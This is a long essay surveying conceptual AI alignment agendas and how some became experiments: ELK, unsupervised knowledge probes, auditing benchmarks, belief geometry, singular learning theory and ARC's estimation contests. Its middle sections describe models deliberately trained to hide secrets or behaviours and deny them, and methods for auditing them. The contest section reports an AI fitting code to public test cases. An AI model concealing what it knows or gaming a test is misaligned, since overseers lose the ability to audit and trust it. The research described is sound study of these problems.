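Logical induction shows that a definition can generate many smaller problems. A researcher picks a property, supposes that a logical inductor's prices lack it, and looks for a trader who would profit. This routine resembles the reductions that helped complexity theory grow. But Garrabrant and colleagues used it so thoroughly in their first paper, which runs to more than 120 pages, that they left fewer easy results for anyone else. The routine also doesn't explain how an agent should choose between actions, which requires another definition.

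In conceptual work, it is generally hard to divide a problem before finding the right way to state it. MATS warns applicants to its theory track that "the right formalization is itself part of the work". By contrast, Wang and colleagues had a fixed set of attention heads to examine from the first day of the IOI project.

Many people can work on ELK separately, because one person can write a proposal in a few days without waiting for anyone else. ARC made use of this when it offered prizes for proposals. But the proposals are alternatives to one another, so even a hundred refuted ones don't add up to part of a solution. In interpretability, two researchers who explain different attention heads have together explained more of the model than either has alone.

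The learning-theoretic agenda is the strongest evidence that conceptual work can be divided. Vanessa Kosoy says it has many research directions that people could start now and pursue in parallel. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out the main problems, the insights so far and the known approaches to solving the problems. It also describes a possible method, Physicalist Superimitation, for making an AI learn its user's values and act on them.

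Kosoy's result on "ambiguous online learning" came out of the larger problem of guaranteeing that a powerful learning system will be safe. Such a guarantee requires a theory of how the system generalises from what it has seen. Kosoy thinks generalisation depends partly on compositionality, which means understanding complicated things as combinations of simpler ones. The easiest place to start studying this was online learning, where a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time. That led to the ambiguous version, in which the learner may offer several answers at once.

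The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading academic meeting, lists Kosoy's talk on the subject between talks on standard topics. Learning theorists could now understand and judge the work without any interest in AI safety. But this left a long chain of reasoning between the theorem and the original goal, and a critic could accept the theorem while rejecting any step in that chain.

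Newcomers can also take on pieces of the agenda. A typical summer project is to explain an existing idea in more detail or more rigorously than before, and perhaps prove some basic results that later work will need. This is manageable in a few months, but Kosoy looks for people who have already proved original theorems, usually doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. By contrast, interpretability's lists of open problems included some that a beginner with a little programming experience could try.

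If Kosoy's description is right, the agenda has plenty of well-defined problems that people could work on separately but is still tiny, so having such problems was not enough to make it grow. Lack of money may be one reason. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher and raised nothing, but this is weak evidence because the agenda has had other backers. Kosoy is also trying to recruit people and so has a reason to present the work as ready for them. A better test of whether it is ready would be to give several newcomers a project each and see how many finished without constant help.

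### The case for definitions and worst cases

Garrabrant and colleagues defend logical induction by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Like AIXI, Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses every computable hypothesis, gives more weight to the simpler ones and can't be run on any computer. But statisticians and machine learning researchers now routinely combine many predictors, give more weight to the accurate ones and penalise complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their market of traders will inspire similar methods for reasoning about logical facts. They also expect systems to be more reliable if engineers can relate their shortcuts to an ideal algorithm known to behave well.

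The comparison shows that an impractical theory can turn out to be useful, but not how often this happens or whether it will happen before developers build very powerful AI. By 2024, when MIRI's leaders closed their agent foundations team, they had come to doubt that its work would become useful in time.

Christiano defends worst-case work partly on grounds of speed. He argues that thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use simple, extreme examples, because a method meant to work in every case has to work in those too. And they don't need to know what future AI will look like if they have already considered a very wide range of possibilities. The Alignment Research Center describes its worst-case assumptions as a way to create "a feasible iteration loop for theoretical research", so it chose the builder-breaker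 method largely to give researchers feedback.

A common objection is that the failure stories involve absurdly simple networks, such as one that only deduces theorems from axioms. Christiano agrees that real networks won't look like this. But he thinks powerful models will probably perform steps similar to logical deduction among many others, and he is sceptical that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on something more complicated. His argument is reasonable for methods that must work on every part of a model, but less convincing for a method that exploits some regularity of real networks, since the simple example may lack that regularity.

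Another objection is that theorists normally study worst cases they can specify exactly, such as a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can specify a whole world. Christiano concedes that this is a real difference, but points out that cryptographers also worked with informal stories before they had precise definitions. He says most theoretical computer scientists leave this stage quickly, but so few people have used his approach in alignment that it may not have been at this stage for unusually long.

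Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible failure story. If the search failed, he expected it to identify "hard cases", simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, which he considered a valuable consolation prize. The method can therefore partly succeed, though this kind of success is harder to present in a paper than a measured improvement.

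He never proposed that most alignment researchers should work this way. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm on paper, he expected that making it work in practice would take orders of magnitude more effort than finding it. If he was right, we should expect far fewer people to work on theory than on experiment, so the small number working on ARC's version of ELK does not by itself show that the method failed.

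## Turning conceptual questions into experiments

Since 2022, many people working on ELK have run experiments on language models instead of playing ARC's builder-breaker game. Experiments gave them faster feedback and results that a conference could review. To run these experiments, they had to change the problem, and each experiment kept a different part of the original.

### Looking for truth without labels

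Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model knows without giving their method any correct answers. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has three steps:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
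2. Run the model on both versions and save the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true.

Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

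The first term is large when the probe's two probabilities are far from adding up to 1, and the second is large when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. In the test closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues filled the prompt with wrong answers to see whether the models would copy them. Most did not, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8.

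The experiment kept ELK's gap between a model's latent knowledge and its output, and training needed no human labels. Unlike in ELK, no facts were hidden from people, who already knew every answer.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's score doesn't distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties. For any such property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms of the score are zero, so a probe that detects animals gets a perfect score. The theorem shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what training finds in practice.

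"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones after either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each review. Accuracy dropped to chance, and many of the probes detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. A subtler prompt said that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answer for companies while classifying other topics fairly well.

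This resembles ARC's human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same trouble, because it is useful for a language model to represent many people's beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent too. They acknowledge that the probes may have detected something simpler than Alice's beliefs, such as whether two words in the prompt matched. They also credit a forum post from December 2022 with suggesting that models might contain many truth-like features. Someone had raised the objection within weeks, and demonstrating it took about a year, but this gave later researchers a specific failure to fix.

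### Models that err on cue

Farquhar and colleagues asked for better testbeds, and Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built one in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, 96 in all. Each model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt but makes a systematic mistake if the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model that sees "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 200 + 145 = 445.

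The main test was to train probes on Alice's easiest questions and use them on Bob's hardest. Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe each method closed:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

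The floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method recovered 75 per cent of the gap, reaching about 0.79, but it used labels for the easy questions. Contrast-consistent search, trained on all the questions without labels as its inventors intended, recovered only 15 per cent. A separate detector, fitted only to the model's internal activations on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

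These models kept two more parts of ELK, the steps from questions people can check to harder ones and from honest contexts to dishonest ones. But the "hard" questions were the most difficult quarter of a dataset whose answers the researchers already had. Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments on questions that defeat human experts would be impractical, because there would be no correct answers to measure progress against. The models' errors were also triggered by a name in the prompt, not by any reason to deceive.

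### Models with something to hide

More recent experiments train models to hide what they know. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced 20 "Taboo" models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word does not appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) used Taboo models and two other kinds. One follows an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal, and the other gives advice suited to a man or to a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each model's secret.

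The most effective trick, which needed no access to the model's internals, was to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. This and a related trick revealed the instruction or the gender more than 90 per cent of the time. Interpretability tools also helped the auditor in most settings, but less. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations contain little trace of it.

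In an earlier draft, the interpretability tools looked much better on the Taboo models. Cywiński and colleagues had trained those models only on the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the tools' advantage disappeared. Evidently, a method can succeed on a testbed because of how researchers built the testbed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against this in *AuditBench* by varying the training. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. They used two methods to train each behaviour into a model and two to train the model to deny it, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about what the model was hiding, for a total of 896 investigations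 per set of tools.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI write many fragments of text for the model to complete, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent. Changing the model's activations by adding a direction meant to make it more honest reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though on one model that secretly opposed AI regulation they raised the investigator's score from 1 success in 16 to 8 in 16. On the hardest group of models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

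AuditBench also shows that fast feedback can mislead. Full investigations were too slow for everyday work, so Sheshadri and colleagues improved their tools using a quicker proxy metric that measured whether a tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools scored well but still didn't help, because the investigator ignored them, got distracted or failed to draw the right conclusion.

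Both projects kept ELK's uncooperative model and used an auditor who starts out ignorant. In AuditBench, the auditor looked for habits of the model instead of facts about the world. This is a substantial change, because a model with no bad habits could still know about a theft that its owners have missed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that refuse sensitive topics because of how their developers trained them. This makes the concealment less artificial, but the evaluators still know the truth about those topics.

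### When nobody has the answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came closer to the original problem. They tested methods for getting true answers on tasks that people can't label. Some methods use no labels and others learn from easier questions. Earlier tests had been too kind, they argue, and they built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks would probably have:

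- **Distractions.** Something other than truth may stand out more to the model. On a set of political claims, nearly every method sorted statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. In arithmetic problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the answers cost most methods more than ten percentage points of accuracy, while changing the tense of an answer cost most of them two points or less.
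- **Imbalance.** Dangerous cases are rare. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe computer commands, only one method ranked malicious commands well, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a large model. It had learned from a separate set of easy questions, and on a smaller model it managed only 0.67.
- **Questions without an answer.** A good method should be less confident about political values than about arithmetic, but the methods were about equally confident about both.

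Combining several methods helped only in some cases. The researchers withheld the correct answers during training but used them to score the results, which nobody could do in the situation ELK describes. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method for catching lawbreaking that humans would miss could therefore fail undetected until it failed catastrophically. Better benchmarks can remove known causes of failure but can't show that none remain, which is why ARC wanted a worst-case argument.

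### Whether ELK grew under other names

ELK arguably grew, because these researchers are all trying to recover something a model knows and doesn't say. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a steady series of such projects from 2025 and 2026, on hidden objectives, lie detection, unsupervised elicitation and models that explain their own activations. None of the titles contains "latent knowledge", so anyone searching for ELK would miss them. Arb Research's estimates also support this view, since they put more staff on this experimental work than on ARC's present topic. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, kept the old name for its project.

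On the other reading, a neighbouring problem grew while ELK faded. LessWrong's ELK tag has 56 posts from 2022, 20 from 2023, 11 from 2024 and 14 from 2025, though prizes inflated the 2022 figure and people may have stopped using the tag. Citations are stronger evidence for this reading. Farquhar et al. and Mallen et al. cite ARC's report, but Cywiński et al., Sheshadri et al. and Canavan et al. do not. AuditBench instead cites "auditing games", in which teams compete to find a flaw that someone has planted in a model. Someone who had never heard of ELK's diamond in the vault could have designed the same benchmark.

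The second reading seems more accurate for the problem ARC posed, and the first for the broader aim. More people are now trying to find out what models know, but they work almost entirely on cases where somebody can check the answer. This counts as progress on ELK if the methods keep working when nobody can check, and the stress tests give reason to doubt that they will. ARC sought measurable problems in a different way, by restating part of its agenda as mechanistic estimation.

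### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Some theorists of agents and learning have taken a similar approach. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) argues that an AI agent's safety depends on its goals and beliefs, and asks mathematicians to define both precisely enough to measure them. The research group Simplex can already measure beliefs, at least in simple cases, using theory from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

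Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss (0 or 1), and repeats this forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. Bayes' rule gives the ideal beliefs:

| Digits seen so far | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to toss the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

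A single 1 is twice as likely to have come from the fixed 1 as from the coin, because the coin lands on 1 only half the time. After two 1s in a row, the second must have come from the coin, so the next digit is certain to be 0. The three probabilities in each row add up to 1, so each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For more complicated machines, the points can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

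Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the output of such a machine. They calculated the ideal belief b for each sequence, recorded the network's 64 activations a, and used linear regression to find the W and c that make

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The predicted fractal appeared in the activations. It also appeared when they fitted the formula to only 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

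Shai and colleagues also tested whether the network represented only its prediction for the next symbol. They used a machine with 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network evidently represented information useful only for predicting later symbols.

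As with ELK, the researchers built the machine, so they knew the right answer. Extending this work to real language models is hard because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found only one candidate that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tries using text that looks natural but has one hidden property that the researchers control.

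### Counting the ways to be nearly right

Timaeus, another research organisation, works on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to study models in which many settings of the weights do the same job. Its central number is the *learning coefficient*, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss, or error, is within ε of the minimum. In simple cases, for small ε,

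V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

If a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and those settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favors the one with the lower λ, so λ works as a measure of simplicity.

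Nobody can calculate these volumes for a real network, so researchers sample random weights close to the trained ones and estimate

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the samples stray. Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this local version of λ while a small language model trained, and used it to divide training into five stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists what happened in each. The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. In the third and fourth stages it began to form previous-token heads and induction heads, two of the classes that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. Nobody has determined what mainly changed in the fifth.

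Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the geometry of the loss is connected to what a network learns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) adds some support from a related measurement of how a model responds to small shifts in its data. It found 510 interpretable groups of responses in a model with 14 million weights, and 50.8 per cent of them matched features that sparse autoencoders had found. This overlap is a useful correctness check because the two methods start from different principles. Neither result shows that the theory can identify a dangerous model.

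Barez and colleagues list "developmental interpretability", the study of how models learn, as one of six orientations within mechanistic interpretability. Arb Research classifies experimental work on eliciting latent knowledge as interpretability. When theorists turn a question into an experiment on a network's internals, the work tends to be credited to interpretability and the researchers counted there, which makes interpretability look larger and the conceptual agendas smaller.

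### What conversion requires

Turning these questions into experiments depended on knowing the correct answers in advance. The experimenters knew them because they had planted a secret, trained in an error or built the process that generated the data. Simplex and Timaeus also started with quantities that mathematicians had already defined, so they could go straight to measuring them. The networks were either small enough to train or had public weights.

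Neither theory came from MIRI's agenda, however, so their success is weak evidence that MIRI's own questions can be turned into experiments. One of those questions has partly made that transition. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that blocked the sluice-gate controller. Let φ be "both cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the proof system can establish □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove φ, so both cooperate.

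In that argument, the programs can search for proofs forever. If they can only search proofs of at most k symbols, two identical FairBots still cooperate when k is large enough, but nobody has a good estimate of how large. Levine suggests programming two such agents in a weak logical system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. A newcomer could try this without first proving a theorem. However, the result would apply to short programs with perfect access to each other's code, which are very different from two companies' AI agents negotiating a contract.

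Logical uncertainty is harder to turn into experiments. Researchers could test whether a language model's confidence in unproved mathematical claims matches how often those claims turn out to be true. But the theory of logical induction guarantees good behaviour only eventually, so poor results from a real system would not count against it.

Nobody has yet turned the problems of trust in a successor and counterfactuals into experiments that preserve the original question. Both problems concern what an agent *should* do, while an experiment records what a system does. A researcher could ask a thousand language models to approve their replacements and learn a lot about those models, but would still need a theory of justified trust to say which of them chose well. The same difficulty is clearer with counterfactuals, because nobody can observe what would have followed from actions an agent didn't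 take, and theorists disagree about what the right answer would be.

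## Two public contests for the same research agenda, 2022 and 2026

ARC has held two contests for outsiders. In early 2022 it asked for ways to solve ELK, and its own researchers judged the answers. In 2026 it asked for programs that predict how a neural network behaves, and a computer scored them. Between the two, ARC restated part of its agenda so that it could measure progress. Comparing the contests therefore gives some idea of what a conceptual agenda gains and loses when its progress can be measured.

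### The ELK prize

ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed training strategies. It received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800. Another 24 proposals earned honourable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000.

In an early round, 25 people sent in 30 distinct proposals. If that ratio held, about 160 people entered in total, which is a lot for a problem that takes a long report to explain. It is unclear what they did next. Some may have moved to other alignment work, but few can have stayed with ARC's version of the problem, since Arb Research found only a handful of people working on ARC's topic in 2025.

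A newcomer who wanted to continue had no obvious next task. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor writes that ELK made sense to them as philosophy, but that it was hard to think of experiments anyone could run on current models.

### From heuristic arguments to a benchmark

Later in 2022, ARC published a paper on *heuristic arguments*, which it considered central to its approach to ELK. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by presuming that things are unrelated until somebody finds a connection. For example, the first estimate for the fraction of numbers below 2³⁰ with an even number of prime factors is a half, because there is no obvious reason for even or odd to be more common. If the true fraction were far from a half, ARC would expect there to be a reason, and the estimate should change once someone points it out.

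Explaining a model's normal behaviour might help with ELK by exposing abnormal behaviour. If researchers could show that a model usually predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there, they might notice when it predicted the same image for another reason, such as a tampered camera. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

For about three years ARC had no standard for how good an estimate should be. In 2025 it decided that an estimate should beat random sampling. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote that its theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022, and he credited the more specific goal. The post was also meant to recruit staff, and it announced several results that were not yet ready to publish. But his explanation is plausible, because researchers could now check by proof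 or by experiment whether a method was good enough.

The goal also has a practical use. Suppose developers have a detector that labels a model's output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They could search for inputs that raise the average label and train the model to lower it. But they would need to know the average, and if catastrophes are rare enough, they could run the model for years without seeing one.

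In Neyman's example, the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each has a probability of one in a million. If researchers can tell from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating each condition's probability takes roughly a million samples, so all three take about 3 million. Estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. At a million samples a second, the separate estimates would take three seconds in total, and the direct estimate would take more than 30,000 years.

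The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. Researchers would therefore need a good explanation of the network before trusting the shortcut.

### The matching sampling principle

Suppose we want to estimate the average output of a network M, with weights θ, over random inputs x. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. We write ε² for 1/N, so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error.

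ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every type of network has an estimator G that does at least as well as sampling in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation π of the network's structure. In the formal version, the network also takes a second input c, called the context. There are four requirements:

1. The explanation π is no longer than some fixed multiple of the length of θ.
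2. G takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
3. On average over random contexts, G's squared error is no larger than that of sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
4. G is *mechanistic*.

With ε = 0.01, for example, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must average at most one ten-thousandth of the variance. The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, because a short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

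ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives a network's average output from its structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones already checked. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a simple structural argument predicts an average output of 0. If someone then tries 100 inputs and gets a 1 every time, sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, unless it was also given an explanation of the pattern.

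That would be a strange way to treat an ordinary function, but it makes more sense for an AI system that can recognise tests, because the system might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

In mechanistic estimation, unlike in most interpretability research, only an algorithm has to read the explanations. Neyman therefore expects explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. Researchers don't have to measure whether an explanation helps people, which is one of the hardest things to measure in interpretability.

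### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC began with networks that nobody had trained. In these, random numbers serve as weights, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total z for one unit follows a standard bell curve, its average output is

E[max(z, 0)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Estimating this from 10,000 random values of z would typically give an error of about 0.006, and halving the error would take four times as many values. The formula is exact and requires almost no computation. In later layers the totals depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve, so the simple formula becomes less accurate. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, carries more statistics from layer to layer, starting with averages and correlations, then adding measures of how lopsided the distributions are.

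ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. But it broke down as networks became deeper. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts online machine learning competitions, launched a contest to improve on the method.

Entrants submitted code that received a network's weights and had to predict the average output of every unit in its last layer. The organisers compared the predictions with averages from a very large number of runs. A submission's score on each network was

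mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computation it used and B is the budget. Lower is better, and using less than a tenth of the budget brings no further benefit.

| | ELK prize, 2022 | White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A training strategy in writing | A program |
| Main judge | ARC's researchers | An automatic score |
| Participation | 197 proposals | 311 ranked entrants in Phase 1 |
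| Prize money | $274,000 | $150,000, of which $30,000 was for the best ideas |

The new contest gave much faster feedback. In its first phase, a team could submit up to 50 programs a day. ARC said it was exciting that some of its core problems now seemed open to "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics". It described its earlier prize problems as either more educational or less central to its agenda.

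The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, however. Entrants in 2026 had much better AI tools, and the task had changed along with the judging. The 2026 contest used networks with random weights, which have no latent knowledge to elicit.

### Which methods led

ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, but it allowed any method, including sampling. Phase 1 used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations on sampling.

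In the contest's networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Several teams replaced random directions with the same set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions, and saved computation by skipping units that almost never fire. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, describes one entrant's proof that, for an idealised network with infinitely wide layers, no fixed set of that size could improve on this one by more than about 0.02 per cent, unless some directions had negative weights. The proof concerns how to sample well, whereas ARC hoped the contest would show how to avoid sampling.

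ARC and AIcrowd then made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2. AIcrowd says this was to help methods like cumulant propagation. The change had a large effect. The table gives scores in billionths, including those of Puffi, a Phase 1 team that entered both kinds of method. Scores from different phases are not directly comparable because the networks were different.

| | Phase 1: 256 wide, 32 deep | Phase 2: 1,024 wide, 16 deep |
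|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 647 | About 1,200 |
| Improved sampling | 91 (Puffi) | No figure |
| Mechanistic method | 1,653 (Puffi) | 5.4 (504aldo) |

The Phase 2 figures come from *Everything we tried*, a write-up by 504aldo, a one-person team that ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard in September. 504aldo started from ARC's published method and made it about 200 times better than plain sampling. At this shape, the evidence supports ARC's claim that an algorithm can outperform sampling by reasoning from the weights.

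jamesrahenry measured how the outcome depended on the shape of the networks. The depth at which sampling began to outperform a simple formula-based method rose from less than 24 layers at a width of 64 to at least 48 layers at a width of 1,024. At a width of 256 it was about 32 layers, which was the shape of the networks used in Phase 1.

ARC's choice of a different network shape for Phase 2 is defensible, though it could look like changing the standard for success. GPT-2 small is 768 units wide and has 12 layers, the same ratio of width to depth as the Phase 2 networks. The comparison is rough because a language model's layers are more complicated, but Phase 1's networks were unusually narrow for their depth. ARC wants a method that works for every type of network, but Phase 1 showed that it doesn't yet have one.

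Nobody outside the leading teams knows how the best entries worked. The top entry on the final Phase 1 leaderboard had about a fifth of the error of the standard set of directions, but its author published no explanation. The entry's pattern of computation resembled that of methods that run the network on chosen inputs. In Phase 2, 504aldo could see that the leading entries were more accurate and used less compute, but could only guess why.

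The public rankings are provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes by running one chosen program from each team on new networks. One entrant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November. Neither AIcrowd nor ARC appears to have published final results for either phase by early December 2026, so it is still unclear whether the Phase 2 winners reasoned from the weights.

### How well the score tracked understanding

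Entrants found many ways to lower the score without learning anything about networks. 504aldo's last few versions cut the score by 31 per cent with almost no change in accuracy, mainly through faster matrix multiplication. Another entrant found that multiplying a formula's answer by 0.992 cut the formula's error to about a third. Other teams later found nearly the same number, and nobody can derive it. The number may still be useful to ARC because it gives theorists something specific to explain.

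The contest's software also failed to count the additions in one operation, which roughly doubled the budget of anyone who used it. The entrant who discovered this exploit reported it and declared one of their own top scores invalid. The organisers removed two other leading entries whose scores no published method could explain. Another team found GPT-5.5 fitting its program to the public test cases. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside its own counting software.

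The choice of target was probably a bigger limitation. Entrants had to predict averages, for which sampling works fairly well. ARC wants to predict rare events, where it reports that its method has an even larger advantage. A contest on rare events would have been closer to ARC's goal but much harder to score, because even a billion runs would give only a poor estimate of an event that happens once in a billion inputs.

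Most of what entrants learned also stayed private. *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry's original survey, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without public explanation. Prizes for high scores give people a reason to keep good methods secret. The methods may still become public, since AIcrowd has the submitted code and has promised a report on them.

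ARC anticipated part of this problem. It set aside a fifth of the prize money, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improved its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) discourage heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can understand. Scores still affected who won this prize, because ARC expected to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries first and to reward the new mechanistic ideas that improved performance most.

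The entrants who did publish helped one another. One shared a dataset of 500,000 networks that other teams used, and another built a strong entry largely out of parts that rival teams had described. After 504aldo released code, a participant said it had helped them get unstuck, and that 13 identical copies had appeared under other people's accounts. This sharing is a sign of increasing returns, which the 2022 contest had little chance to produce because each proposal was an alternative to the others. Because of the copies, the number of entries overstates the number of people contributing ideas.

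### The parts of the agenda without a score

Michael Winer, another ARC researcher, explained in a 2026 overview how the contest's problem fits into ARC's larger plan. ARC would watch a model's training, record structure as it forms, and turn that structure into explanations for an estimator. ARC would then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to make that estimate very small.

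Winer calls the first step, building estimators for different kinds of network, "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend its methods to transformers and another to work on a problem from physics, and neither would need to wait for the other. This makes the work much easier to divide than the original ELK problem, with which the programme began.

The other steps are much less ready for newcomers:

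- **Finding structure.** ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and Winer says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
- **Real data.** Estimators also have to work on the inputs that people actually give an AI system. Winer thinks ARC could divide this problem up eventually, but it takes too much background to hand to outsiders now.
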